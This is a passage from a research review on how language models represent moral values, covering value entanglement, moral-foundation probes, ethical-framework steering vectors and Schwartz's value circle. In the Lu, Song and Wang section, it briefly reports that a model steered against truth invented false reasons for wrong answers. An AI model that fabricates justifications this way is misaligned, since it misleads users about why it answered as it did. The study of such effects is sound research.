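Many models did not separate the two so well. Each number in the table is a correlation over 68 sentences. A model that judged only grammar would score about 0.05 in the first column of numbers, and one that judged only price would score about 0 in the third.

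| Model | Grammar rating and people's moral rating | Grammar rating and people's grammar rating | Price rating and the model's moral rating | Price rating and actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.41 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.03 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.81 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 0.39 | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 0.09 | 0.96 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
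| GPT-5.4 | 0.07 | 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.94 |

Cho and colleagues call this conflation value entanglement. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammar score of −3.77 to an error-free sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop, while people gave it 8.22. The model gave 9.29 to a sentence about using "my retirement saving" to fund clean water, although that sentence contains an error and people gave it only 4.95.

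The most capable models in the test hardly showed the effect. The number of parameters was almost unrelated to entanglement across the models, so size alone does not explain this. Models from the same family tended to behave alike, which suggests that differences in training are the cause.

The distortion was almost entirely one-way. Moral content changed ratings of grammar and price, but neither bad grammar nor an expensive watch changed moral ratings. In every chat model, moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 or above. Cho and colleagues suggest this is because training emphasises moral judgement more.

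The activations were less consistent. In Qwen2.5 7B, the sentences' readings on the moral and grammatical directions had a correlation of 0.75 at layer 21. Their readings on the moral and economic directions had a correlation of 0.37 at layer 9 but −0.80 at layer 17. The model's final price ratings rose with morality, so a forecast based on layer 17 alone would have had the wrong sign.

Cho and colleagues tested whether moral information was causing the errors by ablating the moral direction while models rated grammar and price, and accuracy improved. In Qwen2.5 7B, the correlation between price ratings and actual prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, with similar gains in two other models. This is the best evidence that the overlap affects behaviour, because changing only the moral direction changed judgements that should not depend on it.

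The size of the improvement is still puzzling. The researchers used doubled ablation, which reverses a reading instead of erasing it. If a price rating were the true price plus a share of the moral reading, the reversal would make the model overprice objects in immoral scenes, leaving its ratings as inaccurate as before. One explanation is that the model also represents moral information along other directions, which the reversed reading offset.

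Asking models to reason step by step before answering largely removed the problem. The correlation was no longer significant in any of the 11 models whose grammar ratings had depended on morality, but it remained significant in 4 of the 19 models whose price ratings had. Giving models examples of correct ratings helped much less, and it strengthened the correlation in several of them.

Reasoning may help because the model has to identify the errors or the object before it chooses a number. It may also help the model interpret the question. For OLMo 3.1 32B, adding a one-sentence definition of economic value cut the correlation between moral and price ratings from 0.89 to 0.01. The model had probably been rating how good the scene was, and could rate the price once the prompt defined "value". With the same definition, Gemma 3 4B's correlation rose from 0.89 to 0.95, so misunderstanding the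 question cannot explain every case.

### One axis or several

Kidney donation is moral but also pleasant to read about, so a general good-bad axis could have produced these results. Cho and colleagues tested this with morally neutral scenes that ranged from pleasant (a hot bath on a cold day) to unpleasant (a decomposing rat behind a cupboard). If a general axis were responsible, pleasant scenes should have raised grammar ratings as much as moral ones did.

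Across the 11 models, pleasantness correlated less with grammar ratings than morality did, averaging 0.18 compared with 0.37, and its correlation was significant in only one model. Part of the gap may come from the scenes, since a dead rat is less bad than the attack on a crowd in the moral set. The results for price were more mixed. Pleasantness was significantly related to price ratings in 8 of 19 models, and in Qwen2.5 7B its correlation was 0.85, higher than morality's.

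The researchers also wrote new sentences that paired moral acts with unpleasant circumstances and immoral acts with pleasant ones. In Qwen2.5 7B, the link between morality and grammar fell from 0.38 to 0.30 after they adjusted for pleasantness, and the link between morality and price did not fall. Moral value therefore has some influence separate from pleasantness, at least in this model.

Lu, Song and Wang (2025), in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, argue that a much broader axis represents both "good" and "true". They asked Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct whether it supported or opposed 175 statements on topics such as abortion, and defined the axis as the direction along which its activations varied most. At layer 28, a statement's position on this axis correlated with the model's decision at 0.89.

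Steering along the axis also made the model judge news headlines as more positive and choose "correct" over "incorrect", but did not affect its choice between "apple" and "banana". When steered against the truth, the model often invented reasons for its false answers. For example, it defended putting "ice" before "house" in alphabetical order by writing that "i" comes before "h".

The steering results show that one direction can influence several kinds of judgement, but not that the model represents goodness and truth as the same thing. Lu and colleagues derived the axis when the model was about to support or oppose a statement, so it may mainly represent whether the model is about to answer "yes" or "no". Questions to which "yes" means something bad, such as whether a headline is negative, would distinguish a good-bad axis from a yes-no axis.

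Their most striking figure is also weaker evidence than it looks. The positions of true and false statements about letter order on the good-bad axis correlated at 0.995 with their positions on a separate truth axis. But if all the true statements were at (1, 1) and all the false ones at (−1, −1), their horizontal and vertical positions would correlate perfectly, even though those axes are at right angles. Only the cosine between the two axes, or statements that vary in goodness and truth independently, could show that the axes coincide.

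Evidence also suggests that no single direction holds everything a model represents about good and bad. *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026) reports a valence direction that was almost the same in Qwen3 models of different sizes and moderately similar in other families. In Qwen3-4B, a probe for positive and negative sentences scored 0.909 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the experimenters removed the valence direction and retrained the probe, it still scored 0.907. This fits the suggestion that moral information survived elsewhere when Cho and colleagues reversed one direction.

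### Faithful association or error

Kozlowski and colleagues regard the overlap between scales as part of what words mean. They tested this by whitening the embedding space, which other researchers had proposed as a way to reduce side effects. Whitening evens out how much the vocabulary varies in each direction and so removes much of the overlap. It made the models' ratings less like people's, lowering the average correlation between them by about 20 per cent.

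By contrast, when Cho and colleagues intervened on the moral direction, ratings of grammar and price became more accurate. They regard the overlap as a confusion that people do not make.

Both conclusions can be true of the same model, because the two studies measured different things. The survey measured associations, such as whether winter is kind or cruel, for which the only standard is what people tend to say. Cho and colleagues measured grammar ratings, which can be checked against the number of errors in a sentence, and they deliberately made morality useless for finding that number. Gemma 3 27B appears in both studies. Its embeddings reproduce the links people make between scales, and its grammar ratings depend on moral content.

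If the only information available is that something is kind, it is reasonable for a model to use the overlap to guess that the thing is also soft, since the two often go together in ordinary text. When the sentence contains the relevant evidence, such as a wrong verb ending, the overlap adds nothing and should not affect the answer. On this view, the errors come from how the model uses the overlap. The success of step-by-step reasoning supports this, because it removes most of the errors without changing the model's parameters.

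The claim that people do not make this confusion is well supported only for grammar. Cho and colleagues compared the models' price estimates with retail prices and did not ask people to value the objects. Even the grammar test gave people little chance to go wrong, because they were told to consider the number of errors. People who had to answer quickly might also give a sentence about cruelty a lower grammar rating.

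The overlap already exists after pretraining. Cho and colleagues found significant correlations between moral and other readings in models that had not yet been trained to follow instructions. They suspect that the overlap arises partly because the word "good" has many uses, and that later training reinforces it by rewarding good outputs of every kind. In the middle layers of Qwen2.5 7B, the correlations were about the same before and after this later training, but at some layers of Mistral-Small 24B they differed by more than 1, which means they changed sign. A developer who measures the overlap after pretraining therefore cannot assume that its size or even its sign will stay the same during later training.

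## Whether moral concepts form one structure or several

Cho and colleagues treated morality as a single scale, from very wrong to very right. But people condemn a bully, a cheat and a traitor for different reasons, and a language model could represent those reasons as different directions. A developer who trains a model to be kinder may also make it fairer or more obedient, depending on how much structure the three concerns share.

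### Three possible structures

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Orion Reblitz-Richardson describes three possibilities:

- All moral concerns could use one direction, with cosines near 1. The model would then register that a sentence is about morality, but not which concern it raises.
- Each concern could have its own direction at a right angle to the rest, with cosines near 0.
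- The concerns could have distinct directions with a common part, which would put the cosines somewhere in between.

In the simplest version of a common part, every pair of concerns has the same cosine c, and each concern's direction v is a mixture:

v = √c · s + √(1 − c) · u

Here s is the part that every concern shares, and u is the part specific to each concern. Both have length 1, and each u is at a right angle to s and to every other u. If c is 0.25, the care direction is 0.5 times s plus 0.87 times its own u, and the fairness direction is 0.5 times s plus 0.87 times a different u. The two directions overlap only through s, so their cosine is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

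A push of 1 along the care direction would therefore raise the fairness reading by 0.25. But training might move the model along only part of that direction. Movement only along s would raise the care and fairness readings equally, while movement only along care's own part would leave the fairness reading unchanged. So knowing the exact cosine isn't enough to predict how far training on one concern would spread to another.

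### Moral Foundations Theory

Most researchers who test these possibilities take their list of moral concerns from Moral Foundations Theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and their colleagues developed. It holds that people's moral judgements draw on at least five innate concerns, called foundations: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Each has an opposite, such as harm for care and betrayal for loyalty. The theory's proponents later added liberty, with oppression as its opposite.

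Moral foundations theory sorts its foundations into two sets. Care, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they hold groups together. In surveys, the weight people give each set helps predict their politics.

Some psychologists do not accept that morality has several foundations. As Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, the theory of dyadic morality reduces most moral judgements to the perception that one party is harming another. On that theory, people condemn the desecration of a grave because they perceive a victim. Surveys support an intermediate view, since they often find that moral concerns form two groups, with the concerns in each group varying together. This division also differs between cultures, so a model without it would not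 necessarily differ from people in general.

### Six probes

Reblitz-Richardson trained one probe for each of the six foundations to distinguish 32 sentences about that foundation from 32 neutral sentences of similar length, structure and topic. Each probe's weights gave a direction. The models were three OLMo models from the research institute Ai2, before any training to follow instructions.

The probes separate moral sentences from neutral ones, so the care direction shows how much a sentence concerns care or harm, not whether the conduct is kind or cruel. Value training is meant to change what a model approves of, which these probes don't measure.

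At layer 7 of the smallest model, the cosines between the foundations' directions ranged from 0.19 for care and authority to 0.33 for loyalty and authority, with a mean of 0.26. By the formula above, the common part makes up about a quarter of each direction's squared length.

To check whether the method created the overlap, Reblitz-Richardson built six more probes in the same way for sentiment, formality, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their mean cosine was 0.013. This check on the method is useful, but these six concepts are largely unrelated. Probes for six kinds of illness or six sports might well share a common part too. The comparison therefore does not show that moral concerns overlap more than other families of related concepts.

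The six moral directions spanned five dimensions, measured by the number of principal components needed to explain 90 per cent of their variation. Five is the most that six directions can span after their average is subtracted, and six random directions also reach it. The result rules out a single moral direction, but it doesn't show that the directions represent separate concerns.

The common part formed early in pretraining. The mean cosine was 0.06 before training and 0.34 after 5,000 steps, then declined to 0.29 by step 36,000. The probes were already about 97 per cent accurate at step 5,000.

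However, the directions depend heavily on the examples used to estimate them. Reblitz-Richardson estimated them again in a larger OLMo model, using the Moral Foundations Vignettes, short scenarios that psychologists had tested on people. Directions for the same foundation from the two sets of text had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, while directions for different foundations within the original set had a mean cosine of 0.41 by the same method.

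Part of this gap comes from the method, because the directions within a set share the same neutral sentences, and five vignettes per foundation give noisy averages. Still, a care direction that changes this much with the choice of sentences would be a poor basis for a forecast.

The probes showed no sign of the individualizing and binding groups. Six foundations can form two groups of three in only ten ways, so even a perfect match with the theory would have a one-in-ten probability of arising by chance. That is above the usual threshold of one in twenty, so the test could not have confirmed the theory. The estimates do not favor it either. At layer 7, the mean cosine was nearly the same within the theory's groups (0.265) as between them (0.26). The most consistent pairing was care with sanctity, which come from opposite groups.

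### When two concerns conflict

A dilemma raises two concerns at once. In one example, which sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following the rules would mean hours more agony. For each of the 15 pairs of foundations, Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe on 20 such dilemmas, again with neutral sentences for comparison. If a model represents a dilemma by combining its two concerns, the dilemma's direction should lie largely in the plane spanned by the directions of those concerns.

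A dilemma's direction is partly composed of the directions for the two moral foundations it involves. At the layer where the share was highest, an average of 12 per cent of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane of those two foundations, compared with 4 per cent for planes from two foundations that the dilemma did not involve. The two foundations contributed almost equally. Dilemmas that shared one foundation were also more alike, with a mean cosine of 0.27 compared with 0.20 for those that shared none.

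The other 88 per cent is harder to interpret. Reblitz-Richardson suggests that it represents the conflict itself, such as the tension between two claims. But the dilemmas were also short narratives, while the sentences for single foundations were plain statements. Reblitz-Richardson attributes another difference between the two sets to this change of style. Separating the effect of style from that of conflict would require testing stories with no moral conflict.

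### Fourteen models and real posts

Yu and colleagues studied more models, in seven pairs from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Each pair had one model that was only pretrained and one that was also trained to follow instructions. They used five foundations, leaving out liberty, with about 200 short scenarios for each. They found each direction by the difference of means, using comparison texts that described breaches of social convention instead of neutral events.

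Yu and colleagues then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. In every pretrained model, each of the five directions separated posts about its foundation from non-moral posts. They conclude that models distinguish the foundations much as people do, and that this supports theories with several moral concerns over one based on harm alone.

The separation was modest. Given one post about authority and one non-moral post, a typical pretrained model's authority direction would rank them correctly about 61 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for loyalty and 50 per cent for guessing. These figures come from each foundation's best layer among those where the direction pointed the right way. In the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, the direction pointed the wrong way at a third of the layers.

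The arrangement of the foundations also differed from the theory. Posts about loyalty and posts about authority were only 0.06 to 0.27 standard deviations apart, so the models barely distinguished the two. In 12 of the 14 models, fairness was closer to authority than to care, although the theory groups it with care. Sanctity was separate from the others in 12 models, although the theory groups it with loyalty and authority. If anything, the foundations formed three clusters: care, sanctity, and a combined cluster of fairness, loyalty, and authority.

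This counts against a single moral direction, but it is weaker evidence against the harm theory of human judgement. A model can easily distinguish a post about an injury from one about a disgusting meal because the posts use different words. Someone who condemned both acts as harmful would still describe them differently.

Yu and colleagues also steered the models and had them answer a questionnaire that measures the foundations in people. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, steering along a foundation's direction changed its score in proportion to the steering strength. This is better evidence than separation alone because it links the directions to behaviour. However, the measure tracked only the foundation that each direction was meant to affect, so a care direction that raised every moral score equally would have produced the same result.

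Training to follow instructions made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B but made all five moral foundations less distinct in Qwen2.5-7B. It also cut the effect of steering by about half or more in the Qwen models, but increased it in the smaller Llama and in Mistral.

### Ethical theories

Moral foundations are kinds of concern, whereas ethical theories, or frameworks, explain what makes an act right. Deontology judges an act by the rule it follows, utilitarianism by the welfare it produces, and virtue ethics by the character it expresses. Frameworks often agree about what to do but disagree about why. A Kantian (a deontologist who follows Immanuel Kant) and a utilitarian may both refuse to deceive a friend. The Kantian refuses because deception uses a person merely as a means, and the utilitarian because the lie would do more harm than good. They disagree about what to do when a lie would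 save a life.

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, trained probes on scenarios about deontology, utilitarianism, virtue, justice and common sense in six models, then tested each probe on the other four kinds of scenario. They reasoned that if models had only one good–bad direction, every probe should transfer equally well. In Llama 3.3 70B, a probe for deontology classified 67 per cent of virtue scenarios correctly, but a probe for common sense classified only 51 per cent of justice scenarios correctly, which is close to chance. The probes' confidence stayed high even when they failed.

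When the researchers later rephrased the scenarios without changing their meaning, however, the probes' predictions for the old and new wording correlated only weakly. Steering along the probes' directions changed whether a model preferred option A or B, but did not make its ethical judgements more accurate. Xu and colleagues conclude that the probes partly detect the benchmark's wording of each set of scenarios.

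This also weakens the argument from uneven transfer. A probe could fail on justice because the justice scenarios have a different sentence pattern, even if the model judges all five sets along one good–bad direction. Incidental wording can also be prominent inside a model. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct* (Dasdan, Shah and colleagues, 2026) found that some of the neurons most active on variations of the trolley problem had descriptions about the switching mechanism, but it did not test whether those neurons affected the verdict.

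*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?*, presented at a workshop of the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, reports a partly shared structure across 13 models and six moral systems. Each system had its own direction, but all the directions lay in a small shared subspace that represents whether the model approves. When the experimenters replaced one system's direction with another's, the replacement had largely the same effect, though it worked better for some pairs than for others.

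Two directions can differ and still have the same effect on a model's verdict. As a toy example, suppose an activation has three numbers, and the first determines whether the model approves of an act. If the deontological direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0) and the utilitarian direction is (0.6, 0, 0.8), their cosine is 0.36, so they are clearly distinct. But adding either one to the activation raises the first number by 0.6, so both change the verdict equally. Only a test that depended on the second or third number would reveal a difference.

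### The competing-target test

The toy example illustrates a weakness in ordinary steering experiments. Researchers usually compare a steered model with an unsteered one, or with a model steered in a random direction. Both comparisons can show that a Kantian vector increases Kantian reasoning, but not whether it increases utilitarian reasoning just as much.

Xu and Sun (2026) tested this in *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable*. To build each vector, they took a model's activations under an instruction to apply a framework and subtracted its activations under a neutral instruction, which asked for a decision and its reasons. The Kantian instruction differs from the neutral one in asking for an ethical framework at all and in asking for Kant's in particular, and the Kantian vector contains both differences. A utilitarian vector built the same way contains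 the general request without the Kantian content, so it is a much better comparison than a random vector, which contains neither.

The test has three steps:

1. Build a Kantian vector and a utilitarian vector from the same situations by the same method.
2. Steer the model with each vector in turn, and score every answer for both kinds of reasoning.
3. Compare how the two vectors affect each score.

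Another language model gave the scores, from 0 to 1, according to which standard the answer used, whether it applied that standard to the situation, and whether the standard supported the conclusion. Merely naming a framework earned no credit for applying it. If K(q) and U(q) are the Kantian and utilitarian scores under an intervention q, and k and u are the two vectors, then

specificity = ½[K(k) − K(u)] + ½[U(u) − U(k)]

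Suppose both vectors raise both scores from 0.4 to 0.6. The specificity is then 0, because K(k) equals K(u) and U(u) equals U(k). Each vector would still seem to have worked when compared with an unsteered model, since its own framework's score rose by 0.2. If each vector instead raised only its own score from 0.4 to 0.6, the specificity would be 0.2.

A specificity near 0 could also mean that the model cannot reason in the two ways or that the scores do not distinguish them. As a positive control, Xu and Sun told the model which framework to apply. Specificity was then between 0.74 and 0.98 in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the models could follow either framework and the scores could detect the difference.

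In the main experiment, Xu and Sun set 1/12 (about 0.083) as the smallest useful specificity, and every kind and strength of vector fell below it in all three models. They repeated the test for one kind of vector on 24 more situations. Its average specificity over all 32 situations was 0.02 in Llama, 0.01 in OLMo and close to 0 in Qwen.

In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and could either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's ordinary answer scored 0.83 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning. When told to reason as a Kantian, the model wrote about universal laws and treating the student as a means, and its scores moved to 1 for Kantian reasoning and 0 for utilitarian. Under either vector, its answer barely changed from the ordinary one, and both scores stayed at 0.83.

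That answer could mean the vectors were too weak. Xu and Sun tried stronger ones, and a few passed 1/12. In OLMo, one pair reached 0.12 and another 0.14, although the stronger pair also made the answers worse. The two vectors in each of these pairs still pushed in the same general direction, but one pushed further. Most of the vectors, though not all, can therefore be called interchangeable.

A second scoring model gave the same overall results, although the two scorers agreed only weakly on individual Kantian scores. Checking for identical answers also provides some evidence without a scorer. At the stronger setting in the main experiment, the two vectors produced word-for-word identical answers in 5 per cent of cases in Llama and 8 per cent in OLMo. The figure was 31 per cent in Qwen, but most of those answers also matched the unsteered answer, so the vectors often had no effect there.

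The geometry explains the result. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors had mean cosines of 0.85 to 0.90. If two vectors of equal length have cosine c, the part that distinguishes them makes up (1 − c)/2 of each one's squared length. Here that is 5 to 8 per cent, so the two vectors share over 90 per cent.

Xu and Sun tried steering along the distinguishing part alone. At its natural strength, this had about a tenth of the effect of an instruction, no more than steering along a random direction. Larger pushes achieved between a quarter and four tenths of the instruction's effect before the answers deteriorated. *Where Paths Split* takes a similar approach, extracting directions that discriminate between utilitarian and deontological reasoning and using them to adjust the balance between the two.

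The models can clearly distinguish the frameworks, since instructions work so well, but the attempt to capture the difference in one vector fails. Xu and Sun even replaced the activation of the prompt's last token, at every layer, with the one it would have had under a Kantian or utilitarian instruction, and this also had almost no specific effect. They infer that the model keeps attending to the instruction's tokens as it writes, so no single position holds everything the instruction contributes.

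### What the common part contains

The studies of foundations and of frameworks both found a common part, but it may not be the same in each. It could be moral content, the emotional tone of moral subjects, or the form of the texts and instructions researchers used to build the directions. Each control rules out only some of these explanations.

| Control | Study | What it excludes | What it leaves open |
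|---|---|---|---|
| A separate neutral sentence to match each moral one | Reblitz-Richardson | Overlap from using one set of neutral texts for every concern | Emotional tone |
| Breaches of convention as the comparison | Yu and colleagues | A general sense that someone broke a rule | Tone and topic |
| Sentiment scores for the scenarios' wording | Yu and colleagues | Uniformly negative wording | Unpleasant events in plain words |
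| A non-moral paragraph as long as the frameworks' definitions | Xu and Sun | The effect of a longer prompt | The request itself |

Comparing concepts with the same neutral texts can make their directions overlap substantially even if the concepts are unrelated. Suppose two concepts have average activations a and b, the neutral texts average n, and all three vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The directions a − n and b − n both contain −n. Their dot product is 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 1/2. When Reblitz-Richardson deliberately compared six non-moral concepts with a single set of neutral statements, the mean cosine was 0.53, twice the 0.26 for moral concerns. Each moral concern had its own matched sentences, so shared neutral texts cannot explain the 0.26.

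Form best explains what the framework vectors share, which is mostly a request to analyse the situation from some theoretical perspective. Xu and Sun recorded activations when the model was told to apply an ethical framework but not which one. The common part of the Kantian and utilitarian vectors aligned more closely with the effect of this general instruction than with that of the non-moral paragraph. The vectors for three other ethical theories also shared this common part. It had a cosine of about 0.7 with the common part of the vectors for an economic and a legal perspective, so it isn't specific to ethics.

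However, the request is not perfectly neutral. Steering along the common part alone moved answers towards Kantian reasoning in all three models, though the effect was clearly larger than a random direction's only in OLMo. To check that steering could pass the test, Xu and Sun also built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone. The cosines between these two vectors were much lower, from 0.2 to 0.5, and at twice their natural strength the vectors passed in every model, with specificities of 0.22 to 0.28. The method can therefore separate competing targets when their vectors have less in common.

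This explanation does not cover the foundations, because Reblitz-Richardson used plain sentences with no instruction to apply anything. It also does not directly explain the shared endorsement subspace, because approving of an act and giving theoretical reasons about it are different behaviours, and a model could have a common component for each.

Another way to separate content from form is to cross two properties in one set of examples. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi drew moral questions framed in terms of either rules or consequences from three established benchmarks, and paired each kind with both permissive and prohibitive judgements. A direction for rule-based reasoning therefore cannot succeed merely by detecting prohibition. It could still depend on words typical of that reasoning, such as "duty", and Xu and Sun note that Shi's probes generalise only partly to new phrasings.

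Emotional tone remains the main alternative to moral content as an explanation of what the moral foundations share. Sentences about cruelty or betrayal are more upsetting than neutral sentences about the same topics. The six non-moral probes could not reveal a shared emotional component, because only one of them, sentiment, concerned emotion, and an overlap requires at least two. Yu and colleagues' sentiment scores show that their loyalty scenarios used more positive words than the breaches of convention, while their authority scenarios used more negative words, so negative wording alone cannot explain what the foundations share. This is only weak evidence against emotional tone, because a scenario can describe something upsetting in neutral words.

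The missing control, which Reblitz-Richardson names, is a set of emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral ones. Sentences about grief, illness, storms and narrow escapes would give several emotional directions to compare with the moral ones. If the component shared by the moral directions pointed the same way as the component shared by the emotional ones, it would probably represent emotional tone. A low cosine between the two components would favour moral content. Cho and colleagues' finding that moral value influences a model's other ratings partly independently of pleasantness also favours moral content.

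The three readings predict different effects from training a model on examples of harm. If the common part is moral content, the model's judgements about cheating and betrayal should change even when the questions look unlike the training examples. If it is emotional tone, the model should also respond differently to accounts of storms and illness in which nobody does wrong. If it is form, the change should appear in any prompt with the same form, including in legal or economic advice, and weaken when someone asks about cheating in an ordinary conversation.

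## The circle of human values inside models

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values places ten values around a circle, so researchers can compare the distances between them with the angles between directions in a language model. Moral Foundations Theory, by contrast, sorts moral concerns into groups without specifying how close each concern is to every other.

### Schwartz's theory

Schwartz defines a value as a broad goal, such as security or independence, that guides a person's choices in many situations. In *Basic Human Values*, he argues that people in all cultures recognise the same ten values but differ in how much importance they give each. The table lists nine of them in four groups, in order around the circle.

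| Group | Values | Goals |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | Independent thought and action; novelty and excitement |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | Personal success; status and control |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Safety; restraint; respect for custom |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The welfare of people close by; the welfare of everyone and of nature |

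The tenth value, hedonism, is the pursuit of pleasure and lies between openness to change and self-enhancement. Self-transcendence is next to openness to change, which closes the circle.

A value's position on the circle depends on what happens when people act on it. Someone who seeks personal success often neglects people who need help, so achievement lies opposite benevolence. Success also tends to bring status, so achievement lies next to power. Seeking novelty undermines custom, which puts stimulation opposite tradition.

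Schwartz reports evidence for this structure from samples in 67 nations. The circle also predicts that if an attitude correlates most strongly with one value, its correlations with the others will fall steadily in both directions around the circle. In a European survey of more than 35,000 people, those who gave more weight to universalism and hedonism were more likely to agree that gay people should be free to live as they wish, while those who gave more weight to conformity and tradition were less likely to agree.

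The circle is only an approximation, however. In *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values*, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle (2012) combined 318 tables of correlations covering about 251,000 people. They grouped the tables by similarity into eight clusters, only three of which both fitted a circle well and adequately matched Schwartz's order. They also warn that the mapping technique behind most of the earlier evidence is biased towards producing circles. So a model that represented values exactly as people do would still match the ideal circle imperfectly.

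### What a good–bad axis would not predict

On Schwartz's theory, pushing a model towards one of the ten values should also raise that value's neighbours on the circle and lower its opposites. If the model represented the values only by how good they are, the push would raise all nine others, because people consider all ten desirable.

A model could also combine the two patterns. Suppose each value's direction has a part that all the values share, which makes up a fraction c of its squared length, and a part that points to the value's place on a circle. The cosine between two values separated by an angle θ on the circle is then

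cos(v₁, v₂) = c + (1 − c) cos θ

If c is 0.25, opposite values have a cosine of 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5, so a push towards achievement lowers the reading on benevolence by half as much as it raises the reading on achievement. If c is 0.6, the cosine is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the same push raises benevolence slightly. The circle is present in both cases, but raising one value lowers its opposite only in the first.

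In *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues used a procedure that makes people feel they fall short on certain values, which usually leads them to rate those values as more important. Related values the procedure had not mentioned also became more important, values at a right angle stayed the same, and opposing values actually became less important. In a later experiment, people reminded of achievement did better at a puzzle and gave the experimenter less help. That experiment relied on priming, as did several well-known experiments on warmth and morality that failed to replicate, so it calls for the same caution.

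### Looking for the circle in steering vectors

*Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether steering vectors for different values form Schwartz's circle. It used 20 values, based on a later version of the theory. *Refining the theory of basic individual values* (Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues) had divided the circle into 19 narrower values, splitting benevolence, for example, into caring and dependability. Other researchers later added objectivity.

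The researchers assembled 26,428 items, each with a question, an answer that expresses one value and an answer that is neutral about that value. Nearly all came from a collection of arguments that people had already labelled by value. The researchers turned each argument's conclusion into a question and used its supporting premise as the answer that expresses the value. A language model wrote the neutral answer.

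The researchers used 200 items per value to build steering vectors with seven methods. Four start from the difference between a model's activations on the two kinds of answer. The other three start from behaviour. They either adjust a vector until the model prefers the answer that expresses the value, or estimate how a training step towards that answer would shift the model's activations. For each method, the researchers recorded the average change it made to the model's activations and treated that change as the value's direction.

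With 20 values at equal spacing, neighbours are 18° apart. The theoretical similarity of two values k steps apart, counting the shorter way round, is

T = cos(k × 18°)

This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values five steps apart and −1 for opposites. Schwartz specified only the order of the values, so the equal spacing is the researchers' assumption.

The researchers subtracted the average of all 20 measured directions from each one before computing the cosines between them. In the formula above, this removes the part that all values share and leaves cos θ. They then compared the measured and theoretical similarities of all 190 pairs using Spearman's rank correlation. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-9B before and after training to follow instructions, and for the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B. The last two columns show, in percentage points, how much more often the pretrained model chose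 the answer expressing a value when steered towards it.

| Method | Basis | Qwen, pretrained | Qwen, instruction-tuned | Llama, pretrained | Gain, Qwen | Gain, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAS | Difference in component features | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 10.0 | 19.9 |
| CAA | Difference of means | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.50 | 11.7 | 17.6 |
| SphericalSteer | Rotation towards the difference of means | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 9.4 | 17.6 |
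| ODESteer | Path set by a classifier of activations | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.31 | 9.7 | 6.6 |
| BiPO | Optimised on preferred and rejected answers | 0.12 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 8.9 | 6.3 |
| OPT | Optimised on the answers' probabilities | 0.11 | 0.06 | −0.05 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
| COLD-Steer | Estimated effect of a training step | 0.03 | −0.06 | −0.04 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| No steering | Average activation on answers expressing the value | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.24 | – | – |

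The vectors built from activation differences partly reproduce the circle, unlike those built from behaviour. The best method gives a rank correlation of 0.51, which means that the theory accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the ranks.

Abootorabi and colleagues report a probability below 10⁻¹³ that chance would produce the highest correlation. This calculation treats the 190 pairs as independent, but they come from only 20 vectors, and one unusual vector affects 19 pairs. Shuffling the values around the circle many times would be a fairer test. The correlations near 0.5 would probably pass it, but those near 0.2 might not. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026), which uses Schwartz's circle to help programs detect values in text, includes a circle with the values in random order as a control.

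The researchers ran a smaller check with a revised version of Moral Foundations Theory, which divides fairness into equality and proportionality. They built vectors from 1,200 items based on Reddit posts and put care and equality in one group and proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity in the other. For the methods based on activation differences, the average cosine between vectors in the same group was 0.04 to 0.10 higher than between vectors in different groups. For the other three methods, the difference ranged from −0.03 to 0.03.

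This supports the contrast between the two kinds of method, but it is weak evidence for the theory. As in Reblitz-Richardson's test, there are too few ways to group six foundations (15 here) for even a perfect match to rule out chance.

### Model size and instruction tuning

With CAA, larger models matched Schwartz's circle more closely. The correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.46 between the Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 and 9 billion parameters, and from 0.13 to 0.41 between the Gemma 3 models with 1 and 12 billion. The average activations without steering showed little such trend, and their correlation stayed between 0.16 and 0.22 in the Qwen3.5 models. In larger models, the differences between answers that express a value and neutral ones therefore seem to be arranged more like the circle, even though the overall positions of the value-related texts are no closer to it.

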